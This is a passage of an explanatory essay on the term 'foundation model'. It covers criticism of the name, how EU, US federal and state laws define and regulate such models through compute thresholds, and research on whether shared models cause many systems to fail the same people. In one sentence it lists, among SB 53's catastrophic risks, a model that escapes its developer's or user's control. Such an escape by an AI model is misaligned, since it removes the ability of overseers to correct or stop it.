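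The boundaries of the class are unclear, though. Some of the vision models in use, such as AlexNet and ResNet, predate BERT by years and learned from pictures that people had labeled. Trišović and colleagues count them because they were expensive to develop and easy to reuse. Under the Stanford definition, a foundation model is trained on "broad data", "generally" with self-supervision, so it is hard to say whether these networks qualify. Stanford had identified a class that was broader than language models but had no clear beginning in 2018.

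Researchers and policymakers now use "foundation model" alongside several overlapping terms. Rogers and Luccioni define an LLM as a model that models text and can generate it, is pretrained at large scale (they suggest at least a billion tokens for English), and is used for other tasks. BERT is an LLM by this definition, and so is a model like GPT-4 that accepts pictures but answers in text. A model of proteins is a foundation model but not an LLM.

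A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls "frontier AI" the most common neighboring term in policy debate. BERT was near the frontier in 2018 and no longer is, but it is still a foundation model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in *What Are Generative AI, Large Language Models, and Foundation Models?* that an LLM counts as "generative AI" only when people use it to generate things. The film website's model would qualify if it wrote reviews, but not if it only sorted them. CSET finds no clear hierarchy among these terms and advises anyone who needs precision to spell out what they mean.

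"Large language model" is still the everyday term in AI research. It heads the list of keywords in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, with 1,053 uses. The conference's organizers included both terms in the name of one subject area, "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs". A workshop listed in NeurIPS's *Downloads 2025* also had both "Multi-modal Foundation Models" and "Large Language Models" in its title. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the Stanford definition of "foundation model" as widely used, and applies both terms to OpenAI's models.

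Specialists in risk and regulation often prefer "general-purpose AI", which is close to one of the names Stanford rejected. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats that term and "foundation model" as synonyms and gives Stanford's definition for both.

The term "foundation model" came into use alongside "large language model" but did not replace it. Whittaker's fear that the new term would erase earlier criticism depended on it replacing the old one. Readers who look up large language models can still find criticism from before August 2021, and the report that introduced "foundation model" cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in its first paragraph.

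### Inevitability and attention

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" on Twitter. He argued that it implied every future AI system must rest on these models, which nobody had shown. Emily Bender had a similar worry about the workshop, which discussed how governments, companies and universities could develop the models well. She asked on Twitter, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?"

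Bommasani said in the Stanford podcast that "inevitable" was an odd word for models that already existed, and that only their future development was still open. But this does not quite answer Bender's question, which was whether anyone would be free to refuse to use them. A school or a court does not have to use a model just because it exists. The report addresses the question seriously in its passage on when not to build, although the name "foundation model" does not suggest it.

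Bender's deeper objection was to generality. In a January 2022 interview, Bender argued that a developer who wants a system to work in every situation has to make it fair in every situation, which is impossible. A developer who builds for one community can ask its members about the risks and test for them. Greater capability does not remove this difficulty, because people will use a better model in more places, and its developers will know less about most of them.

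Others thought that "foundation" obscured who was in control. *Foundation models are platform models* (2024) points out that prompting lets many kinds of people program a model in ordinary language, much as they might build on an operating system or an app store. The company that runs the model benefits from their constant use and from the difficulty of switching. Stanford had also considered "platform model" and rejected it. That name would have reminded people that a platform has an owner who sets the terms. This objection to "foundation" also becomes more pressing as the models improve and more people rely on them.

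The remaining complaint was that other research would suffer. Bender feared exaggerated claims would "suck the oxygen out of the room for all other kinds of research". Marcus and Davis agreed, and thought a university as powerful as Stanford was sending the whole field a troubling signal. They complained that the report barely mentioned decades of work on other kinds of machine learning, or what linguists and psychologists know about language and the mind. Malik, who had worked in AI for more than forty years, believed the field regularly puts too much into its current favorite and overlooks the next big idea. He was content for Google and Microsoft to invest in large language models, but he wanted academics to try many different things.

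Bommasani replied that the report was about one kind of model and was never meant to survey AI. He and Liang added that many people at the center also worked on other methods, and that some were skeptical of foundation models. They expected the approaches to complement one another. For instance, a system that reasons by strict rules may have too many possibilities to search, and a foundation model could quickly suggest promising ones. Mathematicians now use AI in much this way, with a language model proposing steps in a proof and a separate program checking them.

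Research did concentrate on these models. PIRA Blog counted 5,410 posters at ICLR 2026 and found signs of work on LLMs or foundation models in 2,260 (41.8%). Linguistics, Bender's own field, has taken up foundation models more than any other field. Trišović and colleagues estimate that 38% of linguistics papers in 2024 used or customized one, compared with 1.5% across all the sciences. Some of those linguists were presumably using a model to study questions they already had, which is not the diversion Bender feared.

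The name was probably responsible for little of this. NLP researchers had reorganized their field around BERT well before Stanford coined the term, and ChatGPT surely did more to attract researchers and investors than a phrase in an academic report. Judging by ICLR, the amount of other research does not seem to have shrunk either, although it makes up a smaller share of the total. In 2026, 3,150 posters showed no sign of LLMs or foundation models, twice as many as all the papers the conference had accepted in 2023.

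## How did the term get into law?

From 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States adapted the Stanford definition of "foundation model" for their own purposes. Researchers can work with a vague definition because little depends on whether an old image network such as ResNet counts, but in law the definition may decide whether a company has to publish safety reports and risk a fine.

Of the lawmakers discussed here, the European Parliament used the term first, in its version of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Parliament approved that version on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the draft's definition of a foundation model. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which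 President Joe Biden signed that October, set reporting duties for "dual-use foundation models". The final AI Act instead defines a "general-purpose AI model", in the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024). The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses "foundation model" and took effect on January 1, 2026.

| Text | Term | How developers make the model | What the model can do |
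|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report, 2021 | Foundation model | Training on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale | Adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks |
| European Parliament's draft, 2023 | Foundation model | "trained on broad data at scale"; "designed for generality of output" | Adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| White House order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Broad data, generally self-supervision, at least tens of billions of parameters | Works in many contexts; performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health |
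| European Union, final AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Any method; self-supervision at scale is only an example | Shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and fits into many downstream systems |
| California Legislature, SB 53, 2025 | Foundation model | "Trained on a broad data set"; "Designed for generality of output" | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |

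The definition in Biden's order begins with wording very close to Stanford's and then narrows it by size and danger. BERT is a foundation model under the Stanford definition but was far too small to fall under the order. When the NTIA, a US government agency, used "foundation model" in a report as shorthand for the order's term, it had to explain that AI researchers used the phrase more broadly.

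The Parliament left self-supervision out of its definition, so a developer could not have escaped the rules by training on labeled data. The draft's explanatory text also echoed the Stanford argument about homogenization. According to that text, quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, developers can reuse each foundation model "in countless downstream AI or general purpose AI systems".

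The final Act moved the EU's definition further from how a model is trained and toward what it can do. Stanford had rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it did not suggest that the model was unfinished. The EU expressed that idea in the definition instead, by requiring that other systems can incorporate the model. California's definition uses the Parliament's abandoned wording almost exactly, including the slightly odd phrase "distinctive tasks", so its drafters probably copied it, directly or through another text. The same three-part definition appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

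### Who has to do what, and when

A research definition only has to pick out a kind of model, but a law also has to specify who has a duty, give them a test they can apply, and set when the duty begins.

SB 53 imposes duties only on developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or elementary calculations. That threshold is some 300 times the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much compute, so a company can qualify before its model is finished.

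Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Deploying a model means making it available to others for more than development or testing. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and sending the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Some of these duties therefore apply even to models a company never deploys.

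The EU regulates "providers", usually from the moment they put a model on the market. The European Union's *Recital 97* (2024) excludes models that developers have so far used only for research, development or prototyping. Under the European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has extra duties because the model may pose a "systemic risk". These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

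### A hospital fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a hospital downloads an open model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The hospital then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own discharge notes so it can draft summaries for family doctors. By the same rule, this takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth as many.

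Under California's SB 53, the original model is a foundation model, but its compute is less than a fiftieth of the threshold for a frontier model, so neither its developer nor the hospital has any duties under the law. It is less clear whether the hospital's version is still a foundation model, because the original was "designed for generality of output" and the hospital wants only summaries, but the hospital has no duties either way.

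The case is harder if the hospital starts from an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. California counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, so the hospital's version is over the threshold. But the hospital is still not a frontier developer, because that term covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute. Its revenue would not necessarily have protected it, since a large hospital group can easily take in more than $500 million a year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's matching law in a similar way, advising that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

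In Europe, the developer of the smaller model does have duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the use of more than 10²³ training operations, combined with the ability to generate language or certain other content, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The 30-billion-parameter model qualifies, though it is well below the level for systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the hospital, that would be 6 × 10²³ operations, more than 30,000 times what it used. The hospital may still have duties for the finished tool, particularly if it counts as a medical device, because the Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them.

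The two laws treat the hospital the same way but the original developer differently. Neither treats everyone who adapts a foundation model as its maker. Doing so would have been a serious mistake, because these models are meant for many people to adapt.

### Why compute?

Legislators wanted rules for the most advanced models that would not burden everyone else. The California Legislature gave this as a reason for SB 53. It said a good definition should use a simple test whose result outsiders can check and, if possible, let developers tell before training whether the law will cover them.

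Compute does well on all of these criteria. A developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, as in the hospital example, and data center records can confirm it. The developer can't know the model's abilities until later, as Liang had pointed out in 2021. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small companies. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros, and notes that only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk.

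One objection is that compute measures what a developer puts into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Newsom raised this in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He warned in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security.

Biology is the clearest example of his concern. Biden's order had set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of the general one. A DNA model trained with as much compute as the hospital's would have exceeded it. The state laws have no such provision. New York's original law did cover some smaller models trained on the output of frontier models, a technique called distillation, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New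 York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators dropped this clause when they brought the law into line with California's in 2026. This was a loss, because distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability at low cost.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models without exceeding the threshold.

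Supporters can reply that a compute threshold only identifies which models deserve a closer look. This reply works better for the EU's threshold than for California's. The European Union's *Chapter V* allows the Commission to amend the threshold and to designate models below it based on other criteria, such as the number of users or the tools the model can use. A provider whose model is above the threshold can submit evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

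The state laws also cover only some of the risks in the Stanford report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Alignment researchers worry about the last of these. A foundation model that makes many companies' hiring tools unfair to women would not meet the definition.

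### The Stanford authors and the California report

In June 2023, a team from CRFM that included Rishi Bommasani and Liang graded ten developers against the European Parliament's draft and found that none fully complied. They had more direct influence in California. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI. Bommasani was a lead writer of the group's June 2025 report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Liang and Deborah Raji, who had proposed a more modest name for foundation models, were also authors.

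The authors recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, drawing partly on CRFM's index of how much developers disclose. They considered compute the best available of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes and to be ready to replace it.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, amended SB 53 the following month to incorporate the findings. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The statute also refers to the report by name. The requirements for published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports therefore draw substantially on the Stanford authors' work. The law follows their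 advice on thresholds less closely. It adds a revenue test for the largest developers, but exempts any model below 10²⁶ operations, however capable.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same template, after California and New York. Illinois added yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

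### A federal test based on capability

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. In June 2026 he signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which concerns "covered frontier models" and does not use the term "foundation model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners.

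This answers the main objection to using compute, since the government tests for a danger directly. But it tests for only one danger, and developers can no longer know in advance whether their models are covered. The order doesn't define its central term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The administration settled the details with developers in August but did not plan to publish them, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

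Who is bound is also disputed. Participation is officially voluntary, but ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can no longer safely refuse to take part. Open models are largely exempt. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the arrangement explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. The hospital could therefore keep using its model whatever the classified test found.

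## Does building many systems on one model make them fail together?

The Stanford report warned that a foundation model could be a single point of failure, because a flaw in it could spread to everything built on it. If one product wrongly rejects someone, others built on the same model may reject them too.

In 2021 the idea that systems built on one model would fail together was mostly an argument. Researchers have since found that AI systems fail the same people far more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. It is less clear how much of this comes from shared models. Some cases are hard for everyone, and systems from different companies often make the same mistakes, as do human experts.

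Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. Hiring already looked somewhat like this. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, pointed out that a single vendor of screening tools, HireVue, had 700 customers, including more than 30 of the Fortune 100. They extended the term to companies whose systems differ but share parts, such as training data or a foundation model. They feared that the same people would get bad outcomes from every system, which they called "outcome homogenization".

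### Rejection by one employer and by all

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote "Picking on the Same Person", and the law professor Deborah Hellman have argued that being shut out everywhere is a different kind of wrong from being misjudged once.

Creel and Hellman begin with a single employer who chooses badly, a manager who interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. This is foolish, but they think it does not wrong the other applicants, because an employer does not owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Employers do have other duties, such as not discriminating by race and keeping to criteria they have promised to use.) A rejected applicant can apply to another company.

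An algorithm can learn arbitrary rules. If the few graduates of Williams College in its training data happened to be poor employees, it may learn to mark down everyone from Williams. A good candidate from Williams loses one chance of a job if a single employer uses the algorithm, but nearly all of them if a whole industry does. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale limits a person's life so much that it needs a justification, and that a rule that doesn't help employers find good workers has none. A rule that does help them has some justification, though perhaps not enough.

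The usual tests for discrimination can miss this wrong. An algorithm may have the same low error rate for men and women, or for each racial group, and still misjudge the same person at every company that uses it.

Since nobody can remove every arbitrary rule, Creel and Hellman propose keeping the same people from being rejected everywhere. Suppose a job has ten qualified applicants. One model selects all of them except Juan, and another, equally accurate, selects all of them except Alice. If every company uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each company picks one of the two models at random for each decision, Juan and Alice both get interviews about half the time, and the companies lose no accuracy. Having more vendors would help less if they all train on the same public datasets.

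People can fail to find a job for reasons other than monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some people must miss out when there are more applicants than jobs, and that a law firm is right to turn down someone who has not passed the bar exam. A high rate of rejection by every employer therefore proves little unless we also know who was qualified.

### The case for sharing

Sharing a model spreads the cost of pretraining over many users. It also lets one improvement reach every application, as Bommasani and Liang pointed out in 2021. If a provider makes its model better at reading resumes from people with unusual careers, every hiring tool that uses the new version can benefit.

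A shared model may also be better than anything a small company could build alone. But fewer errors do not necessarily mean fewer people rejected everywhere. Suppose three companies use their own systems, and each wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, independently of the others. All three then reject only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the companies switch to one shared model that wrongly rejects 5%, a good applicant's chance of being rejected by any one company falls by three-quarters, but all three companies now reject the same 5%, about six times as many as before.

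In this example, monoculture helps employers make accurate decisions but harms a few people. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can harm employers too.

### Two firms and one algorithm

In a simplified version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cal 0. A randomly chosen firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the other firm then hires the highest remaining candidate on its own list.

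Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm available to both. A recruiter gets the order right half the time. The other half, the recruiter underrates Ana and ranks Ben first, Cal second and Ana last. The algorithm makes this mistake only 30% of the time. The recruiters' mistakes are independent, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same list.

Suppose both firms begin with recruiters. Both recruiters overlook Ana a quarter of the time, in which case the firms hire Ben and Cal. Otherwise one firm hires Ana and the other hires Ben. The total value the firms can expect is

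0.75 × (10 + 2) + 0.25 × (2 + 0) = 9.5

or 4.75 each. Now one firm switches to the algorithm. It spots Ana more often than its rival does, so its expected value rises to 6.05, while the rival's falls to 4.45. The rival can do slightly better by switching too, which brings it up to 4.5. But with a shared list, a single mistake hides Ana from both firms, and this happens 30% of the time. The expected total is now

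0.7 × (10 + 2) + 0.3 × (2 + 0) = 9

Both firms are worse off than when they relied on recruiters, and neither can gain by going back alone.

| Expected value to a firm | If the other firm uses a recruiter | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own recruiter | 4.75 | 4.45 |
| Uses the algorithm | 6.05 | 4.50 |

This happens only if the algorithm is somewhat better than the recruiters. With these numbers, both firms will adopt it if it is right more than about 69% of the time. They lose by adopting it if it is right less than 75% of the time, and gain if it is right more often than that.

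Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. A firm that hires after its rival then does better with an independent ranking than with the next name on a shared list. The second condition is that this firm benefits when its rival judges less accurately, because the rival then leaves more good candidates behind.

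The conditions are plausible but not universal. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking or use independent rankings of equal accuracy, so they should use the most accurate one available.

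The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are also small. In one with three candidates, the people hired were worth about 4% less when both firms used the algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm's expected value was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Larger losses are possible in their model, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theory is a good reason not to assume that a more accurate shared tool must improve hiring overall, but it does little to suggest a disaster for employers.

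### Measuring outcome homogenization

The harm to applicants is harder to see in ordinary statistics. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly turn down two of ten excellent candidates. If all three turn down the same two people, those two have no chance of a job at any of the companies. If each company turns down a different pair, everyone still has a chance. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

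Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure that tells the two cases apart. They take the share of people whom every system fails and divide it by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

H = (share of people whom all systems fail) ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

Suppose three systems each fail 10% of people. If their failures are independent, all three will fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of people, or 10 out of 10,000 applicants. If all three in fact fail the same 200 applicants, or 2%, then H, the observed rate divided by the expected rate, is 2% ÷ 0.1% = 20. A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same people only as often as they would by chance.

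Dividing by the expected share lets researchers compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones, but it also means that H can be high when few people are affected. If three systems all fail the same 10% of people, H is 100. If they all fail the same 1%, H is 10,000, although only a tenth as many people are affected.

A high ratio also doesn't show that the systems have anything in common. Suppose a tenth of applicants send resumes with a confusing layout. Three unrelated systems each fail 55% of these applicants and 5% of the others, so each fails 10% overall. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, all three will fail about 1.7% of applicants, and H is about 17. Hard cases alone can therefore produce a ratio almost as high as the 20 in the first example. To find out whether sharing causes systems to fail together, researchers have to vary the amount of sharing and keep everything else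 the same.

### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues did this first with training data. They trained three simple models on a sample of the US Census Bureau's survey records on 3.6 million people to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version, all three models learned from the same people, while in the other, each learned from a separate group of the same size, drawn at random from the same population. They ran similar experiments on 1,000 German credit records and on a dataset of about 22,000 American law students, with four types of model and 25 runs for each setup.

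The models that learned from the same people generally had a higher ratio, so they more often made mistakes about the same individuals. In the credit and law school data, this was true even where the two versions had nearly the same error rates, so checking only the accuracy of each model would not have revealed the difference. But in some of the census results, the ratio was as high or higher when the models had learned from different people.

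The census data also support Creel and Hellman's point about individuals. The ratio was consistently higher for individuals than the version the researchers calculated for racial groups, which stayed near 1. An audit that compared only racial groups would therefore have found almost no sign of systems failing together.

Bommasani and colleagues next tested foundation models. They used celebrity photographs to train systems for two tasks, detecting whether a person was wearing earrings and whether the person was wearing a necklace. They built the systems in three ways. Some were versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text, fine-tuned with all its parameters open to change. Others used "linear probing", which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top of it. The rest had CLIP's network design but started from random parameters and learned only from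 the celebrity photographs.

The systems trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by linear probing and then fine-tuning. The researchers had expected systems to fail together most often with linear probing, where they share an entire model, and least often when trained from scratch. They suspected that the systems trained only on the celebrity photographs had all learned the quirks of that one collection, and that CLIP's much broader training had kept the others from doing so.

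This experiment tested the worry in the Stanford report almost directly, and the result went against it, but the test was narrow. The systems without a foundation model still shared all of their data and their network design. The experiment therefore compared one form of sharing with another, and it does not show what would happen if several companies stopped using a common foundation model and each trained a model on its own data.

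The researchers also adapted RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to four tasks, including sorting movie reviews and detecting hate speech. Because no person appeared in all four datasets, they compared texts with male terms, female terms or neither. Linear probing again had a higher ratio than fine-tuning, as they had predicted. BitFit, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, had about the same ratio as full fine-tuning, which can change all of them. The number of parameters that systems share is evidently a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

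These results suggest that sharing components can make systems fail the same people, but the effect depends on which components the systems share and how developers adapt them.

### Commercial systems

Toups and colleagues studied nine commercial services, using another team's records from 2020 to 2022. Three services recognized spoken commands, three judged emotions from faces, and three classified texts as positive or negative. The providers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. The three services in each group had processed the same three or four datasets, for a total of eleven datasets across the groups.

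On every dataset, all three services failed together and succeeded together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with expected shares and ratios calculated from the failure rates that Toups and colleagues published.

| Task and dataset | Failure rates of the three services | Expected share that all three fail | Actual share | Ratio |
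|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | about 4 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | about 5 |
| Positive or negative text (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 9 |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

The highest ratio in the table is for AMNIST, where the problem was smallest. All three services failed on about 60 of its 30,000 recordings, when fewer than one such failure would be expected by chance. On DIGIT the ratio was only about 5, but when one service got a recording wrong, there was a good chance that the other two did too.

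These failures mostly persisted as the products improved. Amazon's service made about 300 fewer mistakes in 2021 than in 2020 on one dataset of 12,000 texts. It corrected 78 mistakes on texts that Google's and Baidu's services had also misread, but it made 78 new mistakes on texts that both of the others got wrong, so its changes did not reduce the number of texts that all three misread. Across the study, improvements mainly helped people who already had another service that worked for them. Both competitors had failed on only 10% of the corrected cases, although such cases made up 27% of those available to correct.

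Toups and colleagues could not tell whether shared components caused the shared failures, because the companies disclosed too little about how they had built their services. They found evidence that hard cases were part of the explanation. In one set of face pictures, each labeled by ten people, all three services failed more often on pictures the labelers disagreed about. But the services also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labelers read the same way. The researchers calculated that difficulty alone could explain the overall pattern only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which they considered extreme.

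They also compared two AI models with two board-certified dermatologists. All four had judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. Both pairs made errors on the same images more often than chance would predict, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. Doctors learn from similar textbooks and teachers, so it isn't surprising that they make similar mistakes. People's judgments would not be independent even without shared algorithms, so comparing AI systems with a baseline of independent errors can make them look worse than the people they might replace.

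How often the models failed together varied with the patient's skin tone, while the doctors showed no significant difference. For patients with the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For patients with the lightest skin, they failed together 1.5 points less often than they would have. A second opinion from another AI model may therefore protect a dark-skinned patient less than a light-skinned one.

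### Different language models, same wrong answers

If the trouble comes from relying on one model, companies could use several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this would help. It used models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public rankings, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (349 models).

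Good models will agree on right answers, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face's ranking, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

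Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Random guessing is a lenient standard, however, because the wrong options in a test are rarely equally tempting. Human students also tend to fall for the same ones. The best models may also agree more because the only questions they still get wrong are the trickiest. If the official answer to a question is itself mistaken, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The finding does show that choosing models from different companies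 doesn't guarantee independent judgments, but it leaves open how much of the agreement comes from the models' common origin.

To see what this could mean for job seekers, the researchers had 20 language models rate 60 real resumes against 30 real job descriptions, and used the ratings in simulated job markets. In the first simulation, firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75%. Using different models therefore left out far fewer people than using one model would have, but far more than random ranking would. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, which a random ranking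 would ignore.

In the second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs higher on their own lists of preferences, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. When they accepted one, the other firms moved down the list, so monoculture did not reduce the number of people who found work. The number of applications a person sent also mattered less, because a single model ranked them the same way at every firm. If the firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely if the firms all used one model.

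For employers, Kim and colleagues found the tension between accuracy and variety that Kleinberg and Raghavan had described. Among markets where firms used language models, those where every firm used the same randomly chosen model were the worst at matching the best applicants with jobs. But the best results came when firms used the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

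The simulation weakens the simplest argument against monoculture, that it puts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture mostly changes *who* doesn't get one. Creel and Hellman's objection still holds, because the people at the bottom of a shared ranking are at the bottom for every employer, and will be again the next time they look for work. The average for applicants who found jobs doesn't include these people.

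### Sameness in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests leave little room for variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead gave more than 70 language models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, and scored the similarity of two answers by how closely their lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction.

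Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly chosen answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some answers were identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

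Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated requests are a poor comparison. Two slogans for the same phone case will share words and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. This explains only part of the effect, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

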